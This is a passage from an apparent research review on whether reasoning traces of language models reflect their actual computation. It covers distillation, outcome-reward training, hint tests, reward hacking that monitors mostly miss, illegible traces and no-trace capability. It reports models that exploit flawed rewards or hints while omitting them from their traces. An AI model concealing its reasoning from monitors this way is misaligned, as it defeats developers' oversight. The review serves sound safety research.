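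Even when trained on correct traces, a model sometimes produced an invalid trace and then a correct path. In a separate experiment, 87.9 percent of correct paths followed a valid trace when the mazes were about as hard as those in training, compared with 51.8 percent on the hardest mazes.

The swapped traces contained no information about the maze, so their benefit must have come from something else, such as the extra computation that writing them allowed. Lanham and colleagues found no such benefit when they replaced a trace with dots, but their model hadn't been trained on dots. The maze models also differ greatly from ordinary language models, because they weren't trained on English and the traces they learned to imitate came from an algorithm. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results after fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same task, but warn that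 the model's earlier training makes that test harder to interpret.

Li and colleagues took 4,618 correct solutions from their teacher, the open reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, and corrupted them in different ways before training the Qwen student on them. The solutions were long traces written in ordinary language. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training traces | Average score |
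|---|---|
| None (the student before distillation) | 56.7 |
| Correct and unaltered | 66.3 |
| A separate set that ended in wrong answers | 63.1 |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 70 percent of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final worked solution | 49.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters more than the content of its steps. Their results support this for isolated errors, but the experiment with digits is weaker evidence than it looks. If 70 percent of digits are replaced at random, the correct digit still appears 37 percent of the time, because 30 percent are untouched and a tenth of the replacements are correct by chance. Each wrong digit appears only 7 percent of the time. A student that already knows some arithmetic could therefore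 learn that the correct digit is the most likely one. When all the digits are random, every digit is equally likely, and the score drops sharply.

Shuffling the steps removed the benefit here, although a search of the wrong maze did no harm. The difference may be that shuffling destroys the connections between a solution's steps, while each swapped maze trace was still a coherent search. In the maze experiment, swapping only some of the traces lowered accuracy, which recovered as the swapped share approached 100 percent. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than correctness.

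A student can also imitate the style of careful reasoning without answering more accurately. After Li and colleagues trained a student on reasoning with 67 percent of the steps deleted, it used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" 45 times as often as before, but its average score fell to 53.5.

### Distilled students depend on their traces

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, found that three R1-Distill models did not ignore the reasoning they wrote, even though a student can benefit from irrelevant text. They gave models multiple-choice questions on common sense, logic and graduate-level science, and asked for an answer before any reasoning and again after every step. The distilled models' final answer differed from their first in 65 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for instruction-tuned models and 24 percent for two reasoning models,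 Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, that had gone through reinforcement learning themselves.

The changes often corrected a mistake. In the distilled models, the probability of the final answer tended to rise during the trace, often with a jump near the end. In the instruction-tuned models, the probability was mostly flat except on the hardest questions, which suggests that many of their traces were post hoc.

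The difference may arise partly because the distilled models were trained to answer only after a long trace. Before writing one, they were much less certain of their answers than the other models. Instruction-tuned models often reached similar accuracy while rarely changing their answers, so the distilled models may have needed traces for questions that other models could answer without them. Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest two further causes. R1's solutions may have taught the distilled models widely applicable procedures, and the distilled models had no later training on human preferences. Such training might have pushed their traces toward what people like to read.

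#### Dependence without disclosure

A model's answer can depend on its reasoning trace even when the trace leaves out what led the model to that answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found such traces in tests where a cue, either a professor's opinion or a metadata tag, suggested an answer. In the smaller distilled models, traces that never acknowledged the cue often raised the probability of the suggested answer step by step.

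The reasoning models, by contrast, assigned a high probability to the suggested answer before they wrote anything, and it stayed high even when the trace disclosed the cue's influence. Those traces therefore did little to bring about the answer.

*State over Tokens* (2025) gives a more general reason to treat dependence and disclosure separately. It distinguishes reasoning tokens, which carry a computation's state from one forward pass to the next, from reasoning text, which is the same tokens as a person reads them. A model might use "however" as a signal to try a second method, even when the sentence it introduces doesn't contradict the one before. The model would then depend on the word but not on the meaning a reader takes from it.

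Imitation does little to teach a model to mention what influenced its answer. The teacher usually writes its reasoning traces in response to plain questions, without a professor's opinion or a leaked answer in the prompt, so the training data contains few traces in which the teacher acknowledges such an influence. The student also learns to omit any influence that the teacher habitually omits.

### Better answers with less accurate steps

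Developers usually judge a distilled model by its answers. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) also checked the individual reasoning steps. They trained Qwen3-8B on DeepSeek-V3.2's solutions to US medical licensing exam questions, then compared its solutions to 1,273 test questions before and after training. They gave another language model, Kimi-K2.6, the question, the correct answer and one step at a time, and told it to ignore tone and fluency and judge only whether the step was factually correct.

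The most common of 64 sampled answers was right 74.7 percent of the time before distillation and 84.4 percent afterward. The student's confidence also matched its accuracy more closely. But the share of steps with a factual error rose from 30.6 to 50.3 percent, excluding the roughly 9 percent of steps the judge was unsure about. The rate in the teacher's solutions was 17.3 percent.

These error rates depend on the judge, but they rose with every judge and prompt the researchers tried, by 7.7 to 19.8 percentage points. A clinical expert who reviewed 150 steps without knowing which model had written them found errors in 27.4 percent of the original model's steps, 40.7 percent of the distilled student's and 2.4 percent of the teacher's. Filtering by answer wouldn't solve the problem, because the error rate also rose, from 22.1 to 37.5 percent, on questions that the student got right both before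 and after distillation.

The answers improved mostly because distillation changed which option won the vote. It turned 159 wrong answers into right ones and 40 right answers into wrong ones. In 123 of the 159, the correct option had already been the second most common answer, so a small shift toward it was enough. An explanation is harder to get right than an exam answer because it contains many claims about symptoms, mechanisms and other possible diagnoses. The student seems to have learned to write like an expert without all of the expert's knowledge. The error rate rose most in steps that proposed or weighed a diagnosis, from 31.1 to 61.8 percent. The judge may have marked those steps more harshly because it was shown the correct answer, but most of the overall increase remained when the answer was hidden.

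Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the student had begun to choose an answer first and justify it afterward. After distillation, the probability it assigned to the answer before writing any reasoning fell from 0.75 to 0.64, and it settled on an answer later in the trace. This fits the finding that distilled models rely on their traces, but the student's written steps became less accurate as it came to depend on them more.

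The increase in errors was smaller for two larger Qwen students, at about 6 and 8 percentage points. A weaker model, Mistral-7B, made fewer errors after distillation, probably because it had more basic knowledge to gain. The error rate barely changed on a set of school science questions with short explanations. The audit measured factual accuracy rather than faithfulness. A false claim in a trace may be what led the student to its answer, in which case the trace is faithful on that point but could still mislead a doctor.

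### Better answers with less use of the evidence

*Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines whether distilled students still base their answers on a document they have been given. It studies on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own traces during training. At each token, training moves the student's probabilities for the next token toward the teacher's. This gives the student practice continuing from its own writing, which it doesn't get from copying finished solutions.

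The questions were about scientific papers. For each one, the researchers edited the paper so that it supported a different answer, for example by changing a reported value everywhere it appeared. A model that relies on the paper should change its answer. The researchers call it evidence bypass when a model that answered correctly from the original paper gives the same answer after the edit. They compared several ways of training a Qwen3-4B student, all in percent:

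| Training | Correct, original paper | Correct, edited paper | Evidence bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 |
| Answers only | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 |
| Teacher's traces with correct answers | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 |
| On-policy distillation with paired papers | 51.9 | 42.7 | 25.9 |

Every kind of ordinary training made the student more accurate on the original papers and less responsive to the edits. Imitating the teacher's traces increased bypass more than training on answers alone did, although the traces were supposed to teach the student to reason from the paper. After on-policy distillation, the paper supported 57.0 percent of the relevant claims in the student's responses, down from 69.8 percent.

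Bypass grew most on questions where the student already favored the original answer without seeing the paper before distillation. This suggests that training strengthened answers already stored in the student's weights. When the paper is unedited, a student that uses the paper's evidence and one that recalls the answer can behave identically, like the two students with equal losses in the earlier example.

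The last row of the table shows a remedy based on this observation. The researchers trained the student on two versions of each paper that supported different answers, so that a remembered answer would be wrong for one of them. This undid much of the increase in bypass and kept most of the gain in accuracy. Showing the teacher the exact passage that settled each question worked better, reducing bypass to 14.8 percent, below its level before training, and raising accuracy on the original papers to 60.6 percent. However, this method requires someone to mark the passage in advance.

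### Training the answer to follow the trace

*SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to traces three years earlier. Its method is meant to make both the teacher's rationales and the student's use of them more faithful.

The first part addresses rationales that don't support their answers. In a sample of 100 rationales by GPT-3, 42 percent added nothing to the question and 37 percent failed to justify the answer. Like STaR's rationalization step, SCOTT gives the teacher the correct answer, but it also favors words that become more probable because of that answer. For each candidate token t, it adds this term to the usual log-probability:

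G(t) = log [p(t | x, correct answer) / p(t | x, wrong or empty answer)]

When asked why someone with back pain would not enjoy picking strawberries, the teacher model originally wrote that the back "is not a fruit". With the added term and a wrong answer for comparison, it wrote that the spine supports the body and that someone with back pain would be unable to pick strawberries. Human raters judged that 63 percent of the new rationales for one set of questions supported their answers, up from 48 percent.

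The second part changes the student's loss. The teacher also writes a rationale r′ for a wrong answer y′, and the student trains to give that wrong answer when it sees r′:

L_counterfactual = −Σ_k log p(y′_k | x, r′, y′_<k)

Suppose a student ignores rationales and answers "no" to the strawberry question with a probability of 0.9. Its loss is 0.11 when the rationale argues for "no", the correct answer, and 2.3 when the rationale argues for "yes". A student that follows each rationale with a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 in both cases. This loss therefore distinguishes a student that uses the rationale from one that ignores it, which the ordinary imitation loss does not do.

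Wang and colleagues trained another model to predict the student's answers with and without its rationale, and used the difference in accuracy as the faithfulness score. Both parts of SCOTT generally increased this score on four sets of questions, with accuracy close to that of other distilled students. SCOTT students also lost more accuracy when the researchers replaced half the words in their rationales. A student trained on human-written rationales was slightly more accurate, but on CommonsenseQA the same replacement lowered its accuracy by only 1.1 points, so its answers depended little on its rationales. Larger students were more accurate but less faithful, probably because they could answer more questions without a rationale.

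SCOTT marks each training example as factual or counterfactual, so a student could learn to follow the rationale only on examples marked counterfactual. However, the student's greater sensitivity to damaged rationales suggests that it also follows the rationale on other examples.

SCOTT makes a student's answer depend more on its rationale. When Wang and colleagues replaced students' rationales with better ones, SCOTT students improved more than the others, so correcting a SCOTT student's reasoning is more likely to correct its answer. But the method doesn't train the student to report why it wrote one rationale rather than another. If a professor's opinion in the prompt leads the student to argue for the wrong option, the student will follow that argument too.

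## Rewarding only the final answer

Distillation needs a teacher that can already solve the problems. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model instead learns from its own attempts, using an outcome reward. A program checks each answer, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests. RLVR is now a standard part of training reasoning models.

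STaR trains a model only on its successful attempts. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used successor, also uses failed attempts by comparing several attempts at the same problem.

### Comparing attempts at one problem

Suppose the model makes G attempts at a question, and attempt i earns reward R_i. In the version that Yan and Hewitt (2026) use in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, the advantage of an attempt is its reward minus the group's average:

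A_i = R_i − (1/G) Σ_j R_j

The original version of GRPO also divides this by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then changes the weights in the direction:

∇J = E[Σ_i A_i Σ_t ∇log p(z_i,t | x, z_i,<t)]

Here z_i,t is token t of attempt i, which includes both the trace and the answer. The advantage A_i has no subscript t, so every token in an attempt gets the same credit. A positive advantage makes all of them more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable.

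Suppose a model makes four attempts at the earlier problem, 17 × 24 with the answer key left in the prompt:

| Attempt | Trace | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 is prime. 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, total 408 | 408 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, total 408 (but the model copied 408 from the key) | 408 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 58, total 398 | 398 | 0 | −0.5 |
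| 4 | 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, total 418 | 418 | 0 | −0.5 |

In attempt 1, the useless remark that 17 is prime gets as much credit as the multiplication, and so does the decorative working in attempt 2. In attempts 3 and 4, training makes the correct line "17 × 20 = 340" less probable. If all four attempts had been right or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

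Over many attempts, some of these errors cancel out. Take a point in the trace where the model writes a certain line with probability q and otherwise leaves it out. In the simplest case, the average push toward writing the line is:

q(1 − q) × (success rate with the line − success rate without it)

If the model writes the line half the time and doing so raises the success rate from 40 to 80 percent, the push is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. The push is zero for the remark about primes, and also for the sentence "I took this from the key" if the model would give the same answer without writing it. Training therefore favors useful lines on average, but it doesn't favor honest ones unless they are also useful.

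*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a theoretical model in which each step of a trace is a choice among a fixed set of skills. Outcome training reinforces a step only as much as that step raises the chance that the final answer passes. If the correct steps don't have enough of an advantage, training can settle on the wrong sequence, even when the model being trained can produce the right one.

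### What outcome training might do to faithfulness

There is a reasonable argument that rewarding only the final answer should make traces more faithful. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) describes reinforcement learning as a search for the traces that are most useful for solving the task. On a problem the model can't solve without writing out steps, an attempt succeeds more often when those steps contribute to the answer, so the model should come to rely on what it writes. If nobody rewards or penalizes the content of the trace, the model also has no incentive to hide anything in it.

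The opposing argument is that a model with no incentive to hide an influence may still have no incentive to disclose it. If the model can answer without its trace, rewarding the answer gives it no incentive to start using the trace. Guan and colleagues also list ways training could make traces worse. A length penalty or limited space for the trace rewards compression, and ordinary English is far from the most compact way to write. A sentence about the answer key would be easy to cut. Random noise in the updates could also make the wording drift.

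### How often outcome-trained models mention a hint

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran hint tests on MMLU and GPQA questions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The six kinds of hint were a professor's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, a visual pattern marking the right options, an answer in the metadata, grading code that revealed the answer, and a message saying someone had obtained the answer without authorization.

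When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Both rates were higher than those of comparable models without reasoning training. The rates were lower, at 20 and 29 percent, for the two hints that involved misconduct, the grading code and the unauthorized access. Both models also disclosed hints less often on GPQA, the harder set of questions.

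Claude's traces averaged 2,064 tokens when they left out the hint and 1,439 when they disclosed it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. The longer traces often contained an elaborate argument for the hinted option.

Chen and colleagues tracked the disclosure rate during outcome training on tasks such as math and coding. Relative to its starting value, the rate rose early by 63 percent on MMLU and 41 percent on GPQA, then leveled off at 28 percent and 20 percent despite further training.

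These questions were an unfavorable test for the argument that useful traces earn more reward. A model can pick a hinted option without writing anything, so it doesn't need to write a trace or disclose the hint. Chen and colleagues are pessimistic only about settings where the model doesn't need its trace.

### When the reward is for the wrong behavior

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues put hints in the training environments. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, and the model was rewarded for choosing it, which is a simple case of reward hacking. The model learned to use the hint on more than 99 percent of prompts, but in five of the six environments it mentioned the hint less than 2 percent of the time. A developer reading those traces during training would have been unlikely to discover what the model had learned.

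Yan and Hewitt removed the hint and left only a flawed reward. They trained three open-weight models on three tasks. In one, the prompt set a word limit, but the reward went to responses that exceeded it. In another, the model compared two responses that people had liked equally and earned the reward for choosing the one from Google's Gemini. In the third, code earned the reward if it passed some but not all of its tests. The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts with the correct reward.

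By the end of training, the models trained on the flawed reward exceeded the word limit in every run and favored Gemini at least 93 percent of the time. On the coding task, they wrote the kind of faulty program that was rewarded 59 to 67 percent of the time, compared with 11 to 15 percent for the controls. A monitor that read the question, the trace and a description of the intended task flagged only 18 percent of the hacks on average. Its monitorability score averaged 0.13, while a monitor that flagged traces at random would score at least 0.25. Replacing a weak monitor with a much stronger one raised the score by only 0.09.

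On the word-limit task, the traces were mostly about how to stay within the limit, but the response that followed could be three times too long. The average score was about the same when Yan and Hewitt deleted the limit from the prompt, so the result didn't depend on the contradiction.

The omission here may differ from the one in the hint experiments. A model that has read a hint could quote it, but these models had only a tendency that training had built into their weights, and may have had no description of it to report. Some of the traces still contributed to the hack. When the researchers gave the word-limit traces to the original, untrained model, it broke the limit about as often as when given traces that openly stated the goal of exceeding the limit. The word-limit traces listed many topics to cover, which leads to a long response without looking like misconduct.

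### Whether answers come to depend on traces

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether rewarding only the final answer makes a model rely on its chain of thought. They trained small instruction-tuned models on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured two things before and after training.

Causal importance is how much the trace changes the model's confidence in its answer. The researchers cut the trace off after each token k, note the probability p_k that the model then gives to its final answer, and compare it with p_T, the probability after the whole trace:

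CIR = (1/T) Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.95 from the first token to the last, CIR is zero and the trace is probably post-hoc.

A trace is sufficient if it makes sense by itself. To test this, the researchers delete the answer from the trace and ask another model to work it out twice, once from the trace alone and once from the trace and the question. The trace passes if the two answers match. The test is lenient, since a trace can pass with steps missing.

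The main experiment used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points, and they tended to fall where the improvement was smaller.

This is probably because the model didn't need the trace for many of these puzzles. Yu and colleagues also trained the model to answer without reasoning first. On the tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this worked about as well as training with a trace, or better. On a matrix manipulation task, accuracy improved, but the traces shrank to vague plans that didn't carry out the operations. On geometry problems, by contrast, the model wrote out slopes and line equations and used them to find the answer.

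Tasks whose traces scored well before training also tended to have traces that scored well afterward. Training first on a small set of good traces led both measures to rise during the reinforcement learning that followed. Outcome training seems to preserve a model's use of its trace more readily than it creates that use.

Two other studies, each using its own measure of faithfulness, also found that it didn't automatically improve. In *FaithRL* (2026), the evidence supported about half of a model's reasoning steps at the start of training, and ordinary GRPO didn't meaningfully raise that share. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that faithfulness often declined during outcome training in models that answer questions about images.

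### Monitorability that improves without being targeted

The early rise that Chen and colleagues saw has encouraged the idea that monitorability is a "free gift" of outcome training. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* tested how general it is by training two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, on different kinds of problems. The reward depended only on accuracy and format. The researchers measured monitorability mostly with hints. These are the average changes in the monitorability score on tests of science, code and general knowledge:

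| Training data | Best gain in first 300 steps | Further change by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four kinds | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Math | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The first column uses the best score within the period, so random fluctuation makes the gains look somewhat larger than is typical. Even so, most of the improvement came early, and its size depended heavily on the training data. Training Qwen3-4B on science problems alone slightly reduced its monitorability on science and significantly reduced it on code.

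Instruction-following problems ask the model to satisfy explicit constraints that a program can check. Adding a stage of them after training on the other three kinds raised Qwen3-4B's peak monitorability score from 0.54 to 0.64 and the R1-Distill model's from 0.42 to 0.57, though the extra stage also increased the total amount of training. A model's skill at following instructions didn't predict its monitorability, and higher accuracy in general didn't reliably go with a higher score.

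After training the R1-Distill model on easy math problems, the average score was 0.39, compared with 0.21 after training on hard ones that it usually failed. This is consistent with how the update works, because the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. Letting the model write longer responses during training lowered the average from 0.36 to 0.29, although accuracy improved slightly.

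The researchers also found that higher monitorability usually went with lower entropy (more predictable responses) and more attention to the prompt from both the trace and the answer. The answer's attention to the trace tended to be lower when monitorability was higher. A model that attends more closely to the prompt may mention a hint more often without relying any more on its reasoning, and the researchers warn that this could create a false sense of monitorability.

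They checked by changing the conclusion at the end of a trace and seeing whether the answer changed to match. For Qwen3-4B, checkpoints that scored well on hints also tended to do well on this test, but the relationship was less consistent for the smaller model. Attention patterns are only indirect evidence of what a model uses, so the test with altered conclusions deserves more weight.

### Frontier training runs

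OpenAI has reported results from much larger runs. Guan and colleagues applied their 13 evaluations to early versions of the company's o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max at different points in reinforcement learning. Average monitorability rose substantially at the start of both runs and then mostly held steady, apart from a considerable dip in the middle of the Codex Max run. They concluded that reinforcement learning didn't meaningfully degrade monitorability at that scale.

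Some declines don't show up in the average. During o3's training, monitorability scores fell on two sets of science and math questions with hints, probably because the model was writing less on them. Scores also fell on the sandbagging test, though that drop was mostly noise. Across both runs, monitorability tended to rise and fall with the length of the traces.

Guan and colleagues say that two training runs can't establish a general rule, and they still expect compression to become a problem in principle. GPT-6 Astra has since scored lower, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because their architecture, size and earlier training also differ. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability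 across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes part of the expected decline to better base models, and part to reinforcement learning and model-generated data, which can make models better at controlling what their traces contain.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Chen and colleagues, the "free gift" study and OpenAI all found an early improvement that slowed or stopped, so their findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. They differ mainly on how good the result was, and much of that difference comes from what they measured.

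Suppose a hint determines 100 answers and 28 of the traces disclose it. A monitor might catch those 28 and another 40 in which the reasoning shifts abruptly toward the hinted option. If it also clears 90 percent of the traces that the hint didn't affect, the monitorability score is 0.68 × 0.9, or about 0.61. The same model could therefore have a disclosure rate of 28 percent and a monitorability score of 0.61. Neither number measures causal importance, which is whether the answer depends on the trace.

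The tasks also differ in how much the model needs to write. Yu and colleagues found improvements on puzzles where training greatly increased accuracy, and declines where a model could manage without reasoning. The "free gift" study found little benefit from problems that were too hard. The most favorable problems may be those that a model can't solve without written working but can solve with it often enough to learn from. Frontier runs probably contain many such problems, whereas a multiple-choice question with a hint requires little written working.

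The findings on trace length are harder to reconcile. OpenAI found that longer traces were usually easier to monitor, but Chen and colleagues found that the traces omitting a hint were the longer ones, and scores in the "free gift" study were lower when training allowed longer responses. A longer trace can contain more evidence or a longer rationalization. Comparing one model at several stages, as OpenAI did, is also different from comparing the traces that one model writes for different questions.

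The most important difference for oversight is what training rewarded. In the "free gift" study, hints appeared only in the tests, and training rewarded correct answers. In the experiments with reward hacking, training rewarded the behavior a monitor was looking for, and the traces rarely revealed it. Good scores on hint tests are therefore weak evidence that a trace would expose a hack the model learned from a flawed reward. Developers can't rule out such flaws, because no test suite for a complex task checks everything they care about.

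### Whether traces stay readable

An outcome reward doesn't require a trace to be in any particular language, or in sentences. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, with reinforcement learning alone, and its traces were hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. When training R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made traces more readable but slightly reduced accuracy. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) cites other researchers' findings of illegible passages in the traces of frontier models. Its own theory and experiments suggest that this kind of drift arises when outcome training teaches a model new reasoning tasks.

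Some of the most detailed descriptions come from Bronson Schoen, a researcher at the AI safety organization Apollo Research who has read many unpublished traces from OpenAI's models. *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026), a Chinese news article about a podcast interview with Schoen, reports that words such as "craft", "vantage", "illusions" and "marinade" became much more common as training went on. Schoen estimated that they meant roughly what they mean in English about a third of the time. The phrase "disclaimer illusions" might appear in the middle of a math problem, and the model would then continue with the math. This is a secondhand account of one reader's impressions, but it is consistent with a training update that gives a stray word in a successful attempt the same credit as a useful one.

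Traces can also lose most of their content while remaining in plain English. In some of Yan and Hewitt's coding runs, the reasoning shrank to short phrases such as "Output code". The monitor caught more hacks in runs where the trace still contained a draft of the program, because it could check the draft for errors.

Odd wording doesn't necessarily prevent monitoring. Guan and colleagues point out that monitorability scores should fall if strange text hides information a monitor needs, and the scores in their two runs mostly did not fall. But a few recognizable words can be enough for a monitor to predict that a program will cheat, while someone checking a proof or a diagnosis has to follow every step.

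## When a model needs to write its reasoning down

Outcome training strengthened a model's use of its trace most on problems the model couldn't solve without one. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons a model's reasoning might appear in its trace. One is necessity, where the task is too hard for the model to do without written steps. The other is propensity, where the model tends to write its reasoning down even though it doesn't need to.

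A small model may need to write three lines of working to multiply 17 by 24. A larger model may get 408 immediately and still write the same three lines, even though it doesn't need them, because its training data contained thousands of worked multiplications.

Training on written explanations directly increases a model's propensity to write its reasoning down, because it makes explanations more probable. Whether the model needs to write its reasoning down depends on how hard the task is and how much it can work out before it writes anything.

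### How much fits into a forward pass

Some calculations can be split into parts that run at the same time, while others have to run in order. A thousand people can add up a long list of numbers quickly by splitting it among themselves. But they gain nothing by splitting up a chain of lookups, such as starting at Ana's card and following ten contacts when each card names only the next person, because nobody can look up the third card before reading the second.

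A transformer has this problem within a forward pass, because each layer can use only what the layers below it have produced. If each layer can do one lookup, a 60-layer network can follow the chain for at most 60 steps before it has to produce a token. Looking back at earlier tokens doesn't raise this limit, because later tokens can use a result from layer 40 at an earlier token only from layer 41 upward.

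Writing raises this limit. Once the model writes down the name it has reached, the name enters the bottom layer on the next pass, and all 60 layers are available again. After 100 written tokens, the limit is about 60 × 100 = 6,000 steps. Real layers don't each do one distinct step, so these numbers only illustrate how the limit grows.

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* describes a way to measure the limit, based on a 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Opaque serial depth is roughly the longest run of dependent calculations that a model can complete without putting any of it into readable text. It depends on the model's architecture. For example, a looped transformer sends information through the same layers more than once before it produces a token, so going through 60 layers twice gives a depth of 120. *Hillclimbing perplexity is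 bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer.

Extra tokens can also help without adding depth. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* added the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on to the end of each question and had Astra answer without a trace. The numbers contain no reasoning, and because they are part of the prompt, they let the network do more work in parallel but not send a late result back to the first layer. Adding 500 of them raised Astra's score on competition math by 12.4 percentage points, from 77.1 percent. The gain was only 3.7 points on a test of computing hashes, and on one test of strategic reasoning, adding even ten numbers lowered the score by 14.2 points. Lanham and colleagues had found no benefit from filler dots in an older model. For Astra, at least, some of the benefit of a long trace could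 come from its length rather than its content.

### Why a necessary trace is better evidence

If a model can't reach an answer without writing, some of the intermediate results it needs must pass through the text, where a reader has a chance of seeing them. This fits METR's finding that when a clue was too complex to use without written reasoning, almost every trace showed the major steps of working it out. It also fits OpenAI's report that it has seen no evidence of Astra concealing reasoning within ordinary, unrelated text.

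When a model can reach its answer without writing out its reasoning, getting the answer right doesn't require the written reasoning to be accurate. It may still be accurate, but only if training happened to teach the model to report its reasoning accurately. A model that had learned to write plausible justifications instead would give the same answers.

A developer can estimate how often a trace is necessary by asking a model the same questions with and without one. Suppose a model gets 5 of 100 questions right without a trace and 85 right with one. If writing a trace never makes the model miss a question it would otherwise get right, 80 of the 85 correct answers needed the trace. Suppose its successor gets 80 right without a trace and 90 with one. The successor is more accurate, but under the same assumption only 10 of its 90 correct answers needed the trace.

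Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning to reach the answer, the text can leave out something important, such as the influence of the patient's sex in the medical-diagnosis experiment by Bürger and colleagues. That need is good evidence that the text contains the hard steps, but much weaker evidence that it mentions simple influences such as a hint or a bias.

### What models can do without a trace

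No-trace capability is what a model can solve without visible reasoning. Researchers often express it as a time horizon. They record how long each task takes a person, have the model answer immediately, and fit a curve to its success rate, which can be written as:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^a)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, and h is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The exponent a describes how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

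OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured Astra's horizon on competition mathematics at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI cautions that Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of 37 benchmarks and estimated that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3.0 minutes for GPT-5.5. The same team had predicted, using data up to April 2026, that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

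However, their estimate for Astra depends on an assumption about tasks they didn't have. Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten of the benchmarks, so there were too few hard tasks to show where its success rate drops. On the short-answer benchmarks alone, the curve gave a horizon of 150 minutes. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks of tasks that would take a person 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This cut the estimate to about 19 minutes. Other assumptions about the imaginary tasks gave median estimates from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours.

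Success also declines gradually as tasks get longer, rather than dropping sharply at the horizon. With h at 18.7 minutes and the fitted exponent of 0.554, Astra would succeed on 80 percent of tasks that take a person a minute and a half and 26 percent of those that take two hours.

The scores on individual benchmarks are more convincing because they need no imaginary tasks. These are some of the results without a trace:

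| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder version) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition math | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, with an average gain of 19.5 points. The researchers gave Astra a different system prompt, which helped get it to answer without reasoning. The prompt may explain some of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain a rise from 1 to 55 percent.

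The lookup test has the same structure as the chain of contacts, and Astra followed chains of up to ten steps without an error. A trace listing those ten steps used to be good evidence that a model needed to write them down, but it isn't for Astra. Sudoku and KenKen remained hard, perhaps because solving them usually involves trying a number, finding a contradiction and going back. So the same model can need its trace for a children's puzzle but not for a graduate-level science question.

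### How well models can control their traces

Controllability is how well a model can follow instructions about what to include in its trace or leave out. If a model can change its trace on request and still answer correctly, the task leaves it some freedom over what to write, so the trace is a less reliable record of its reasoning.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, a suite of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning trace, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words related to the problem. The score is the share of traces that comply. Thirteen reasoning models scored between 0.1 and 15.4 percent. The models often continued to break the instruction after writing in the trace that they were breaking it.

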